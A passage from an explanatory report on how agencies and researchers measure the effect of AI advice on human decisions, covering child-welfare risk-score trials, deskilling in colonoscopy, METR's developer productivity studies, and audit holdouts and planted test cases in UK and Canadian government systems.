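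Fewer reports may mean that children were safer, but reports measure safety less directly than hospital visits do. When a child is in foster care, people may have less to report about the family even if nothing at home has improved. Reports also depend on who makes them. In Grimon and Mills's trial, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% when workers saw the scores, while those from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6%. Neither change was statistically significant.

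Taken together, the trials show why agreement is a poor guide to either influence or quality:

| Trial | Change in decisions when people saw the score | Change in results |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | The judge agreed with it more often | No significant change in accuracy |
| Grimon and Mills's county | Workers investigated high-scoring children no more often | Less harm in hospital records |
| Northampton County | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

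A manager who judged the tools by agreement would have rated the PSA above the Colorado score. Given the Colorado result, Northampton's supervisors may also have used their score for lower-risk children despite the small average change in that group, by giving more help to some of those children and less to others.

Jason Baron, one of the researchers, told StateScoop for *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the Northampton tool nudges supervisors to pay attention to a family without prescribing what to do. But a score can also replace a supervisor's review. During a trial run in the county, front-line staff didn't see the scores, and supervisors used them to check decisions not to investigate. LehighValleyNews.com reported in *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate* that if the score was between 1 and 8, the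 supervisor didn't have to read the file and the county dropped the matter. The trial run may have been a different stage from the randomized evaluation.

To test that procedure, the county could have supervisors read a random share of the low-scoring files that would otherwise go unread, and count how often they ordered an investigation. This would be a better test than hiding the score because it would show what supervisors would have caught. If they reversed one low-scoring decision in 200, the county could weigh the time saved against the children it would miss.

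### From a single trial to a routine

When Grimon and Mills's trial ended, the county made the scores available for every family. The trial was meant to find out whether the tool worked, and it seemed to. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool cost about $280,000 over two years. If it spared 20 children from maltreatment, it would have saved the public at least $1.25 million. An agency that believes those figures will find it hard to justify withholding any family's score.

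But showing every score also removed the comparison group before it was clear whether the tool's benefit was lasting. The tool seemed to reduce harm by similar amounts for children who entered during the first three quarters of the trial, but not at all for those who entered in the last quarter. This is probably because hospital records ended only a few months later, which left little time for harm to appear, but the benefit may also have been fading. If the county had kept a comparison group, it could have waited for more records and found out.

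If the county had gone on hiding the score for a tenth of families, it would have needed about 13,000 children, or nearly four years at the same pace, to estimate the effect on harm as precisely as the original trial did. If the trial's estimate is right, hiding the scores would have put about 11 more children in the worst 1% of the index over that time, compared with about 20 more in the original trial. That is serious harm for a slow result, and whether it is acceptable depends partly on consent and fairness. The county could reduce the harm by hiding only mid-range scores, if it found that workers mostly ignore them, as Eiermann and colleagues did in Douglas County, but it would then learn nothing new about the families at greatest risk.

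A continuing test could also track measures that need fewer cases, so that the county could see within months whether teams with the score still discussed families differently or whether investigators still found more injuries. Neither measure would prove that children were safer, but if both differences disappeared, the county would have good reason to run a full trial again.

A trial is easier to repeat if the organization doesn't have to design it again each time. A child protection agency could fill in a template like the one NYU gives hospital staff, then reuse the plan and the software for hiding scores whenever it changed its algorithm or hired many new workers.

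Agencies that are only now adopting these tools have the best opportunity to withhold scores at random, because nobody there is used to having them, but they may not take it. StateScoop reports that federal officials are encouraging more states to use predictive models, and that Idaho planned to start a pilot in January and launch it statewide in March. Two months is too short to learn much about harm to children. Idaho could still show the scores for most families from the first day, hide them for a random few, and extend them to everyone if the benefits became clear.

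Workers can evidently manage with scores on only some of their cases. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) study a large American county where a technical problem hid risk scores from child protection workers in afternoon sessions but not in morning ones. The data cover 2020 to 2023 and about 130,000 observations, far more than any of the trials. Time of day is not random assignment, however, because reports that reach the afternoon session may come from different people or involve different problems. The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time and assumes that the gap between them would have stayed the same without the scores. They wouldn't have needed that assumption if the county had chosen the cases without scores by lottery.

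## Why the comparison weakens over the years

A benefits office can learn how its reviewers work without AI advice by hiding the advice on some claims, chosen at random. The reviewers have always worked without it when the experiment starts, but a year later they have had it on most of their recent claims. They may have lost practice at part of the job, learned something from the AI, or begun to try less hard because the advice will be back on the next claim. Random assignment doesn't prevent these changes, so even if the office repeats the experiment every year, it may no longer be able to compare decisions made with the advice to those of reviewers who have always worked without it.

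### Four effects instead of one

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Maggie Wang and Mike Baiocchi of Stanford University split the effect of advice into four. Each one compares reviewers who have different histories but are deciding cases on the same date:

- The *global effect* compares reviewers who have had advice on every case so far with reviewers who have never had it.
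- The *immediate effect* compares reviewers who get advice for the first time today with reviewers who have never had it.
- The *habituation effect* compares reviewers who have had advice all along with reviewers who get it for the first time today.
- The *skilling effect* compares reviewers who had advice until yesterday, and lose it today, with reviewers who have never had it.

The global effect is always the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Suppose the benefits office has had its AI for a year, and the four kinds of reviewer perform like this:

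| Reviewer's history | Correct decisions today |
|---|---|
| Never had the advice | 80% |
| Gets it today for the first time | 84% |
| Has had it all year and has it today | 81% |
| Had it all year and loses it today | 78% |

The immediate effect is +4 points, habituation is −3, and the global effect is +1. The skilling effect is −2, so reviewers have become worse at working alone.

A one-day trial would have found a benefit of four points, most of which later disappeared as reviewers got used to the AI. They may have started accepting wrong advice, or they may have tired of false alarms and started ignoring good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which happened, and suggest refresher training or showing advice only where it helps most. A global effect of +1 could also occur if the AI lowered performance by four points at first and practice then raised it by five.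 In that case, the office should train people before they use the AI on real claims.

An office that only compares its experienced reviewers with and without the advice will see 81% against 78%, a benefit of three points. That is a fair estimate of what it would lose if it switched the AI off tomorrow. But adopting the AI gained the office only one point, because the other two make up for skill that the reviewers have since lost.

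### How a coin toss for each case misleads

When advice is randomized claim by claim, every reviewer sees it on some claims and not on others. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of claims. Reviewers who have never had its advice agree with it 80% of the time. That rises to 85% when they first see the advice, and to 95% once they see it on every claim and have come to rely on it. If they follow right and wrong advice equally readily, each extra point of agreement adds 0.8 points of correct decisions and 0.2 points of mistakes, a net gain of 0.6. The rise from 80% to 95% agreement therefore raises accuracy by nine points.

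In an experiment that hides the advice on half of all claims, reviewers get half as much exposure, so their reliance grows only half as far. They agree with the advice 90% of the time when they see it, and the office measures a benefit of six points instead of nine. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for this error in a long experiment:

Error = −(1 − *p*) × (2*a* − 1) × *h*

Here *p* is the share of claims with advice, *a* is the AI's accuracy, and *h* is how much agreement grows as reviewers get used to constant advice. In the example, the error is −0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or minus three points. Hiding the advice on a tenth of claims would shrink the error to minus 0.6 points.

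The error goes the other way if reviewers trust the AI less each time they catch a mistake. They see fewer mistakes when the office hides half the advice, so they stay more trusting than they would in normal use, and the benefit looks too large. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, this error is greatest when the AI is right 75% of the time. A more accurate AI gives reviewers less reason to lose trust, and whether they listen matters less when the AI is less accurate. In a third version, reviewers gradually learn when to trust the AI. Hiding the advice slows their learning, so the benefit looks too small.

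All three models assume that unaided performance stays the same. If it declines, hiding less of the advice won't correct the estimate. For example, habituation and the loss of skill among the reviewers in the table above might both grow in proportion to the share of claims with advice. The office would then measure a benefit of 3.5 points if it hid the advice on half of all claims, and 3.1 points if it hid the advice on a tenth. The global effect is one point, which the office can't measure from reviewers who have all used the AI.

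Researchers have mostly ignored the problem. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials published since 2023, all of which gave at least some people advice more than once. Only 51 examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lingered after the advice stopped. The count is approximate, since an AI tool did the first reading and Wang corrected its answer to this question 36 times. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used invented cases, where people may not have had time to form habits. An earlier analysis of the Dane County bail trial did test whether seeing the risk score in one hearing affected the judge's later decisions. It found no sign of an effect, but the test may have been too weak to detect one.

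### Switching reviewers on and off at random dates

To separate the four effects, an office needs people with all four histories at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge*, which randomly assigns each reviewer to always have advice, never have it, start on a certain date or stop on a certain date. The name comes from medical trials in which hospitals adopt a treatment one after another, which looks like a staircase on a chart. The wedge is "double" because the reviewers who stop form a second staircase.

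With 20 reviewers and five months, the office might give six people advice throughout and six people none. At the start of each month after the first, one more person would begin getting advice and another would lose it. In the fourth month, the office would estimate the skilling effect by comparing the person who had just lost the advice with everyone who had never had it. It would estimate the immediate effect by comparing the person who had just started getting advice with that same group.

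One person's bad month could therefore look like deskilling. The estimate of the global effect also gets less precise over time, because it can use only reviewers whose advice has not yet switched on or off. In this example, 18 of the 20 reviewers remain usable in the second month and 12 in the fifth. With monthly changes over a year, it would take at least 24 reviewers to have one person with each history. In the simulations described earlier, this design needed 175 reviewers to beat case-by-case randomization when reviewers came to rely on the AI, but more than 5,800 when they lost faith in it.

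Few offices are that large. Wang and Baiocchi say that with a small staff, it may be better to give half the reviewers advice throughout and the other half none, which estimates the global effect more efficiently but can't separate its parts. A compromise would be a single switching date, with five reviewers in each of the four groups. That would detect only large changes, but it would still include some people who had never used the AI and some who had just lost it. If reviewers discuss the AI with each other, the office may have to randomize whole teams, which would require even more people.

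### Evidence of deskilling in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for a skilling effect because doctors do many similar examinations and there is an accepted measure of quality, the *adenoma detection rate*. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a randomized trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

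In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

On days with the AI, the rate was 25.3%, so the AI appears to add about three points compared with unaided days in the same period. But before they had the AI, the same doctors' rate was about three points higher than 25.3%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI caused the decline, the clinics were in the same position as the benefits office that measures a benefit of three points but has really gained less. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors in the comparison groups of other colonoscopy trials may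 also have lost skill, making AI look better than it is.

It is not clear that the AI caused the decline. The study compared two periods and had no clinics without AI to show what else changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. This would also explain why doctors using the AI found fewer adenomas than they had found without it in the first period. The largest declines were at the clinics with the highest starting rates, which could mean that those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the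 same, but they are too rare for this to be very reassuring.

In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their effort to other parts of the examination, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the colon. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

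*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for it and found none. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimeters:

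| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The margins of error make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a loss of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. The less experienced doctors were also still learning. Their examinations after the AI period came, on average, about a year and a half after those before it, so normal progress could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after they stopped using the AI, although the target was 100.

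Both results may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. Expecting help could also be enough to make people less careful. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. An office that hides advice on a few claims at a time is more like the Polish clinics, so it may measure a drop in effort that would disappear if it stopped using the AI permanently.

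Longer use doesn't necessarily do harm either. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal *Endoscopy*, discusses a Japanese study in which unaided detection kept improving over three years of AI use, especially among doctors who were already good at it. The letter also reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without the AI, and suggests that the AI may distract them with trivial growths. The study was observational, so this could reflect differences between the patients. But if the letter is right, a clinic that tracked only the overall detection rate could miss a decline in finding invasive cancer, the part of the job that matters most.

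### When people refuse to work without AI

An unaided group can also disappear because nobody wants to be in it. This happened to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial of how AI affects programmers. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded their screens to check that they followed the rules.

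The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and even after finishing, they thought it had shortened it by 20%. The AI tools were those of early 2025, so the 19% is weak evidence about today's tools. An unaided group is still useful, because the developers' own impressions would have suggested that AI sped up the work when it had slowed it down.

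METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers turned the trial down than before because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

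Withholding tasks can change the results substantially. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours alone but two hours with AI. Using AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show that AI saves no time. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for the tasks that developers submit, but those tasks no longer represent the work that people want to know about.

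The comparison also weakened because some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran AI agents in the background while working on something else and had trouble saying how long a task had taken. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both margins of error included zero. METR (2026) judged the figures unreliable and thought the true time savings were probably larger.

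METR considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive trials, or setting everyone the same task. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks but would make people who dislike working without AI even less likely to join.

### Does it help to start early?

METR's experience suggests that an office should create its unaided group early, before people depend on the AI, and make unaided work part of the job. The evidence for the second recommendation is stronger.

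METR's developers were volunteers who could choose which tasks to submit and could leave tasks unfinished. Most employees have less choice. In the Polish clinics, the AI switched off automatically on certain days, and the doctors still had to examine whoever came in. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, child protection workers kept deciding cases in the afternoon sessions even though a technical fault hid the scores.

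It is harder to judge when people become reluctant to work without AI. Between METR's two trials, the tools improved and developers got more used to them, but METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes developers became less willing to accept unaided tasks mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the pay cut probably contributed. In the first trial, 93% of the 16 developers had already used tools like ChatGPT, but they still accepted unaided tasks at $150 an hour.

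Having reviewers work without AI will probably become more expensive. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Answers varied widely, and METR considers them weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because the tools' value goes mainly to employers. It suggests a future survey in which respondents would have some chance of actually losing the tools for a month. METR also expects trials to cost more as the extra effort of working without AI grows. Starting early doesn't prevent this, since reviewers who are content to work without AI in the first year may badly want it by the third.

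The clearest advantage of starting early is that the office still has reviewers who have never used the AI. An office that starts after everyone has used it for a year can still measure how much its reviewers depend on it now, but it can't learn how they would have worked if they had never used it. New employees partly solve this, because the office can randomly choose which of them start with the advice. But the result would apply to beginners, who may differ from everyone else. In Norway, AI helped the less experienced doctors and made no clear difference to the experienced ones.

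Even a group that starts early will lose members over time, and their replacements may have trained with AI elsewhere. Reviewers who can't see the office's AI may paste a claimant's letter into a chatbot, and preventing this is much harder than hiding a score. Caseworkers might also put off claims they have to handle unaided, much as METR's developers left tasks unfinished. The office should therefore count the claims still open in each group and include them in the comparison, since they are probably the hardest.

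### When the AI changes too

Wang and Baiocchi assume for all four of their effects that the AI stays the same throughout the experiment. Few offices can guarantee that for several years, because suppliers update their models. A large language model can also adapt to each user, so two reviewers may get different advice on the same claim.

METR's results show how hard this can make a long series to interpret. In its first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, and in the second they took 18% less time for the developers who returned. Between the trials, many developers switched from an AI-assisted code editor to agents that carry out whole tasks. The change in the results combines the effects of better AI, more practice with it, lower pay and the tasks that developers withheld, and the data can't separate these effects.

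An update can also make human influence appear to shrink. Suppose reviewers correct the AI on 6% of claims, mostly because it misreads letters from one hospital. An update fixes the problem, and corrections fall to 1%. The log would look much the same if the reviewers had stopped reading. To tell the difference, the office could keep using the old version on a random 5% of claims. If reviewers still correct about 6% of its recommendations, they are as attentive as before. If they correct only 2%, they have become less careful, perhaps because mistakes are now rare. The office would knowingly be giving some reviewers worse advice, though, and the supplier may not keep the old version available.

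The office should at least record which version of the AI advised on each claim. Before an update, it can run both versions on the same claims for a few weeks and count how many recommendations differ. It can reasonably continue the old series if one in a hundred differs, but it should start a new one if 15 in a hundred do. The first months after a large update will still reflect reviewers' old habits. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people skeptical of it later, so reviewers may keep overruling a new version because of the old one's faults.

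Reviewers who are new to the AI can help to separate changes in the AI from changes in people. Suppose the immediate effect was +4 points before an update and is +6 afterwards, while the global effect has stayed at +1. The habituation effect must then have gone from −3 to −5. The AI has become more useful to someone seeing it for the first time, but the office has gained nothing, because experienced reviewers now use it less well. A manager who looked only at the global effect would think that nothing had happened. (The immediate effect can also change because the claims have become harder, so the office should check whether the mix of claims is the same.)

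Another approach is to assign AI versions to people at random. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody had to work without AI, and nobody could withhold a task, so this design avoids the problems that spoiled METR's second trial. An office could repeat this comparison at every update to learn how much each version improved on the last. To learn how its reviewers would do without AI, it would also need to compare at least one version with unaided work.

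## Audit holdouts and planted test cases in working systems

A trial eventually ends, and its results go out of date as the AI and the reviewers change. An office can avoid this by building a small check into its everyday work and leaving it running. The UK's welfare department and Canada's immigration department both do this. Their checks and similar ones can look much alike, but they measure different things:

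| Check | What the office does | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Audit holdout from AI selection | Sends reviewers a random share of the cases that the AI would have let through | What the AI misses |
| Audit holdout from human review | Lets the AI's decision take effect on a random share of cases, then has auditors check them | What reviewers add to the AI |
| Planted test case | Slips in a case with a known answer, or one with deliberately wrong advice | Whether reviewers notice a problem |

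Zalando held cases out of human review by blocking some of its managers' prices at random. Government departments more often hold cases out of AI selection. This is easier to defend because it gives some people an extra human review without taking one away from anyone.

### The UK's check on its fraud model

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. Fraudsters exploited these advances. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* cites an official estimate of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in a year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with several controls, including a machine learning model that estimates how likely a request is to be fraudulent.

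If the model rates a request as high risk, a DWP employee reviews it and decides whether to pay. DWP pays other requests automatically, usually on the same day, unless another fraud control stops them. But it also sends reviewers a random sample of requests the model rated low risk. A fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), says the sample is meant to find fraud that the model misses and to keep reviewers from assuming that every request they see is suspicious. A public record with the same title adds that reviewers see no risk rating and don't know whether the model sent them the request.

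DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample. It compares the share of high-risk requests that reviewers refuse with the share they refuse in a comparison group, which is half high-risk and half low-risk. If DWP had just counted the refusals in that group, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, because even if reviewers refused no low-risk requests, the group's refusal rate would be half that of high-risk requests. DWP probably weighted the two halves to match all requests, but it doesn't explain the calculation.

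If it did weight them, the meaning of the 2.9 depends on what percentage of requests the model flags. If it flags 5%, reviewers would be refusing high-risk requests about 3.2 times as often as low-risk ones. If it flags 20%, the ratio would be about 5.5. Neither document gives the real percentage.

The ratio also doesn't show how many of the people flagged are honest. If reviewers refused 5% of a representative sample, they would refuse 14.5% of flagged requests, and about 85 of every 100 people flagged would be honest. If they refused 20% of the sample, only 42 would be honest. The lower rate seems more plausible because DWP estimates that fraud and error account for at most £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, though that estimate leaves out the fraud that reviewers stopped. Being flagged usually does little harm to an honest person if the reviewer decides correctly, since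 the typical delay is one day, but a wrongful refusal does much more harm.

### What the same requests could show about reviewers

The model affects which requests reviewers see, but because they never see its rating, they can't copy it. Their decisions are close to human-alone decisions, and DWP could use them to compare reviewers. With made-up figures:

| Reviewer | High-risk requests refused | Low-risk requests refused |
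|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 3% | 1% |

A and B look the same on high-risk requests alone, but including the low-risk requests shows that A's refusals match the model's risk ratings and B's don't. B may be refusing people haphazardly, or may have noticed a kind of fraud that the model doesn't detect. C approves nearly everything. Having a second reviewer independently decide some of the same requests could help DWP find out whose judgment is sound.

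DWP's two documents don't break down results by reviewer. A fair comparison of reviewers would also need random routing and enough low-risk requests per reviewer to distinguish real differences from chance.

The blinding may not stop reviewers from guessing which requests were flagged. If they know that DWP pays most requests automatically, they may guess that a request reached them because a fraud control flagged it. That guess would almost always be right if only one in 50 of the requests they see came from the random low-risk sample, but it would be right only half the time if half of them did. DWP describes a "blend" but doesn't say what share of a reviewer's requests comes from the low-risk sample. The equal proportions apply to the group it uses to calculate the 2.9, which may be only a small part of what reviewers see.

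### Whom the model flags

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flags different groups and how often reviewers then refuse the flagged requests. A value of 2 means that a group is flagged, or refused after a flag, twice as often as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | How often the model flags them | How often reviewers refuse flagged requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
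| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The startling figure for people over 66 rests on only 0.1% of the data, since few people that age can claim Universal Credit. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying. The model flags them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and reviewers find the flags justified little more than half as often for them. DWP accepts that the model isn't working as well as it should for older groups and plans to retrain it.

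DWP counts the result for couples as good because both numbers are below 1, but this test ignores how far below 1 they are. Reviewers refuse flagged couples only about a quarter as often as flagged single people, so the model may be flagging couples on much weaker grounds.

DWP sees a problem for non-UK nationals because the model flags them more often, but reviewers don't refuse them more often than UK nationals once flagged. This could equally mean that the model's flags are about as reliable for both groups. But DWP counts a request as fraudulent if a reviewer refuses it, so if reviewers are harsher on non-UK nationals, their refusals will make the extra flags look justified. DWP could check for this by having a second set of reviewers decide the same requests with nationality hidden, where the rules allow it.

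The random low-risk requests could also show whether the model misses more fraud in some groups than in others, but the assessment doesn't include that comparison. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that the assessment could cover, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional questions.

DWP seems to use a similar mix elsewhere. *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, reports that caseworkers get a randomized mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and don't see the scores. Foxglove learned this through a three-year investigation with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Foxglove doesn't name the benefit, but the algorithm may be the Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative, which gives every housing benefit recipient a risk score, according to the British legal magazine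 Counsel.

Foxglove concludes that the algorithm doesn't influence the outcome of a caseworker's review. But a hidden score can still affect who loses money by making some claimants more likely to be reviewed. Suppose caseworkers find a problem in 5% of the cases they review in every group. If the algorithm sends them 20% of one group and 10% of another, 1% of the first group will lose money, compared with 0.5% of the second.

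### Canada's daily check on visa approvals

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a similar check for visitor visas. Rules written by officers pick out complex applications, and a machine learning model sorts the rest into three tiers. For Tier 1, the simplest, the tool automatically approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer then checks matters such as security and criminal history, and makes the final decision. Officers assess all other applications in full, and only an officer can refuse one. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026) describes three models that work this way, for applications from China, India and everywhere else.

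Every day, officers also assess a random 10% of Tier 1 applications in full. *Differential Treatment in Recruitment and Acceptance Rates of Foreign Students in Quebec* (2022), a parliamentary committee report, gives this figure, citing an internal IRCC document. IRCC expects officers to approve at least 99% of the sample. *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021), which draws on interviews with public servants, reports that the tool met this standard from its 2018 launch until at least February 2020.

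Nalbandian describes the check as blind, because officers don't know that the tool has already approved the applications in the sample. The official impact assessment is consistent with this. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), it states that officers don't know the rules for sorting applications and receive no information about the system's analysis. IRCC's public statement, *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), specifies only that "a certain percentage" of the tool's approvals go to full human review.

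The check gives a direct estimate of how many decisions would change if officers assessed the eligibility of every Tier 1 applicant. Suppose the tool approves 10,000 people, and officers assess 1,000 of them and refuse 10. They would probably refuse about 100 if they assessed all 10,000. This estimate doesn't show whether the refusals would be right.

The check also provides little evidence of how carefully officers work. Tier 1 contains the easiest applications, so an officer who approved everything without reading it would agree with the tool 100% of the time. Officers and the tool may also share the same mistakes, because the tool learned from past officers' decisions. The House of Commons of Canada's *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions* quotes a witness, Gideon Christian, warning that an algorithm trained on biased decisions will repeat them. If today's officers have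 the same biases, the check will show high agreement.

IRCC could better judge whether officers catch real problems by looking at what visitors do after they arrive. Nalbandian reports that IRCC already tracks misconduct by people it admits. Because it randomly picks the 10% of Tier 1 applications that officers fully assess, it could compare misconduct per 1,000 applications in that group with the rest of Tier 1. If officers are catching real problems, the fully assessed group should have less misconduct. When officers refuse only 1% of applicants, the difference will be small and may take years of applications to detect. The comparison would also have to count the honest applicants whom officers refused, and misconduct records can't identify them.

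IRCC uses a different tool for work permits, and officers do see how it has sorted an application. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) explains that officers get the result in a spreadsheet with key facts about the applicant, and that they are trained not to let it influence them. IRCC monitors whether officers make the same positive eligibility decisions as the tool. Unless IRCC hides the result from the officers who do this check, close agreement could mean that the tool is reliable or that officers are copying it.

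IRCC made no such comparison for a third program, Chinook, which displays information from many applications in one spreadsheet and can highlight words and risk indicators. IRCC maintains that Chinook isn't AI and doesn't affect decisions. In 2021, officers refused 42% of the visitor visa applications they processed with Chinook, compared with an average of 26%. *Promoting Fairness in Canadian Immigration Decisions* points out that these figures may be misleading, because offices used Chinook only for overseas applications and the average includes applications from people already in Canada. If IRCC had switched Chinook off for a random share of overseas applications, it would know how much of the gap the program caused.

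### Leaving some flagged cases alone

DWP and IRCC both take their random samples from cases that the AI would have let through, so the samples can't show what would happen if nobody reviewed the cases it flagged. Businesses have a similar problem, and they usually solve it by leaving some of the selected cases alone.

Suppose an online store shows an advertisement to people its software expects to buy shoes. Of these people, 8% buy a pair, compared with 2% of everybody else. The software seems good at choosing buyers, but the advertisement may have had no effect, because the chosen people were already likely to buy. To measure the effect, the store has to hide the advertisement from a random share of the people it chose. If 7% of them buy shoes anyway, the advertisement is responsible for only one percentage point. DWP's 2.9 is like the comparison between 8% and 2%. It is evidence that the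 model is good at choosing requests, but it doesn't measure how much fraud the reviews prevent.

If a card company blocks a suspicious payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest. This is an example of the selective labels problem. Suppose the company would normally block 10,000 payments a month, but lets a random 5% of them through. If 200 of those 500 payments turn out to be fraudulent, it can estimate that 60% of the payments it blocks are honest. It has to accept those 200 frauds to get the estimate, but it could reduce its losses by letting the most suspicious payments through less often, as long as it records the probability of letting each payment through and weights the results accordingly.

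DWP could do the same by paying a small random share of flagged requests without a review. The average advance is about £570, so 1,000 of them would put £570,000 at risk. If 15% were fraudulent and DWP recovered none of that money, it would lose about £86,000. It could then follow the claims to see how many were genuine. The trial would also spare some honest people a delay or a wrongful refusal. But DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" of its system, and whether an agency may lawfully skip such a review is a separate question. DWP would also have to investigate the paid claims thoroughly, or it would count undetected fraud as genuine.

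### Testing reviewers with planted cases

An organization that can't skip human review can still test its reviewers with cases whose answers it already knows. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), lists a similar option called "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. This could mean giving reviewers wrong AI advice to see whether they disagree, or misleading reviewers who have already disagreed to see whether they give in. The first seems more useful for detecting reviewers who approve without reading. Mystery shopping is optional, but the ICO expects organizations to log when reviewers override the AI and why.

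The dangerous command in the Claude Code study was a planted case, and it worked as a test because everyone could agree that the right answer was to refuse it. In a benefits office, a planted case might be an invented claim with a clear doctor's letter, accompanied by AI advice based on a misreading of that letter. The office would have to stop the decision from taking effect and leave the claim out of its ordinary statistics.

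Airports test screeners during real work with software called threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then finds out that it was a test, and the system records whether they spotted the weapon. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so a screener who finds 90 of 100 planted weapons may not find 90% of real ones. If the software adds a weapon to one bag in 50, the results measure how well screeners find weapons when they expect one every 50 bags.

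Frequent tests may help keep screeners alert to real threats as well. But the airport can't assume that screeners would do as well without the tests. If it doubles the number of planted images and the detection rate rises, screeners may simply have come to expect more weapons. An office that wants to track vigilance over several years should therefore keep the share of planted cases the same.

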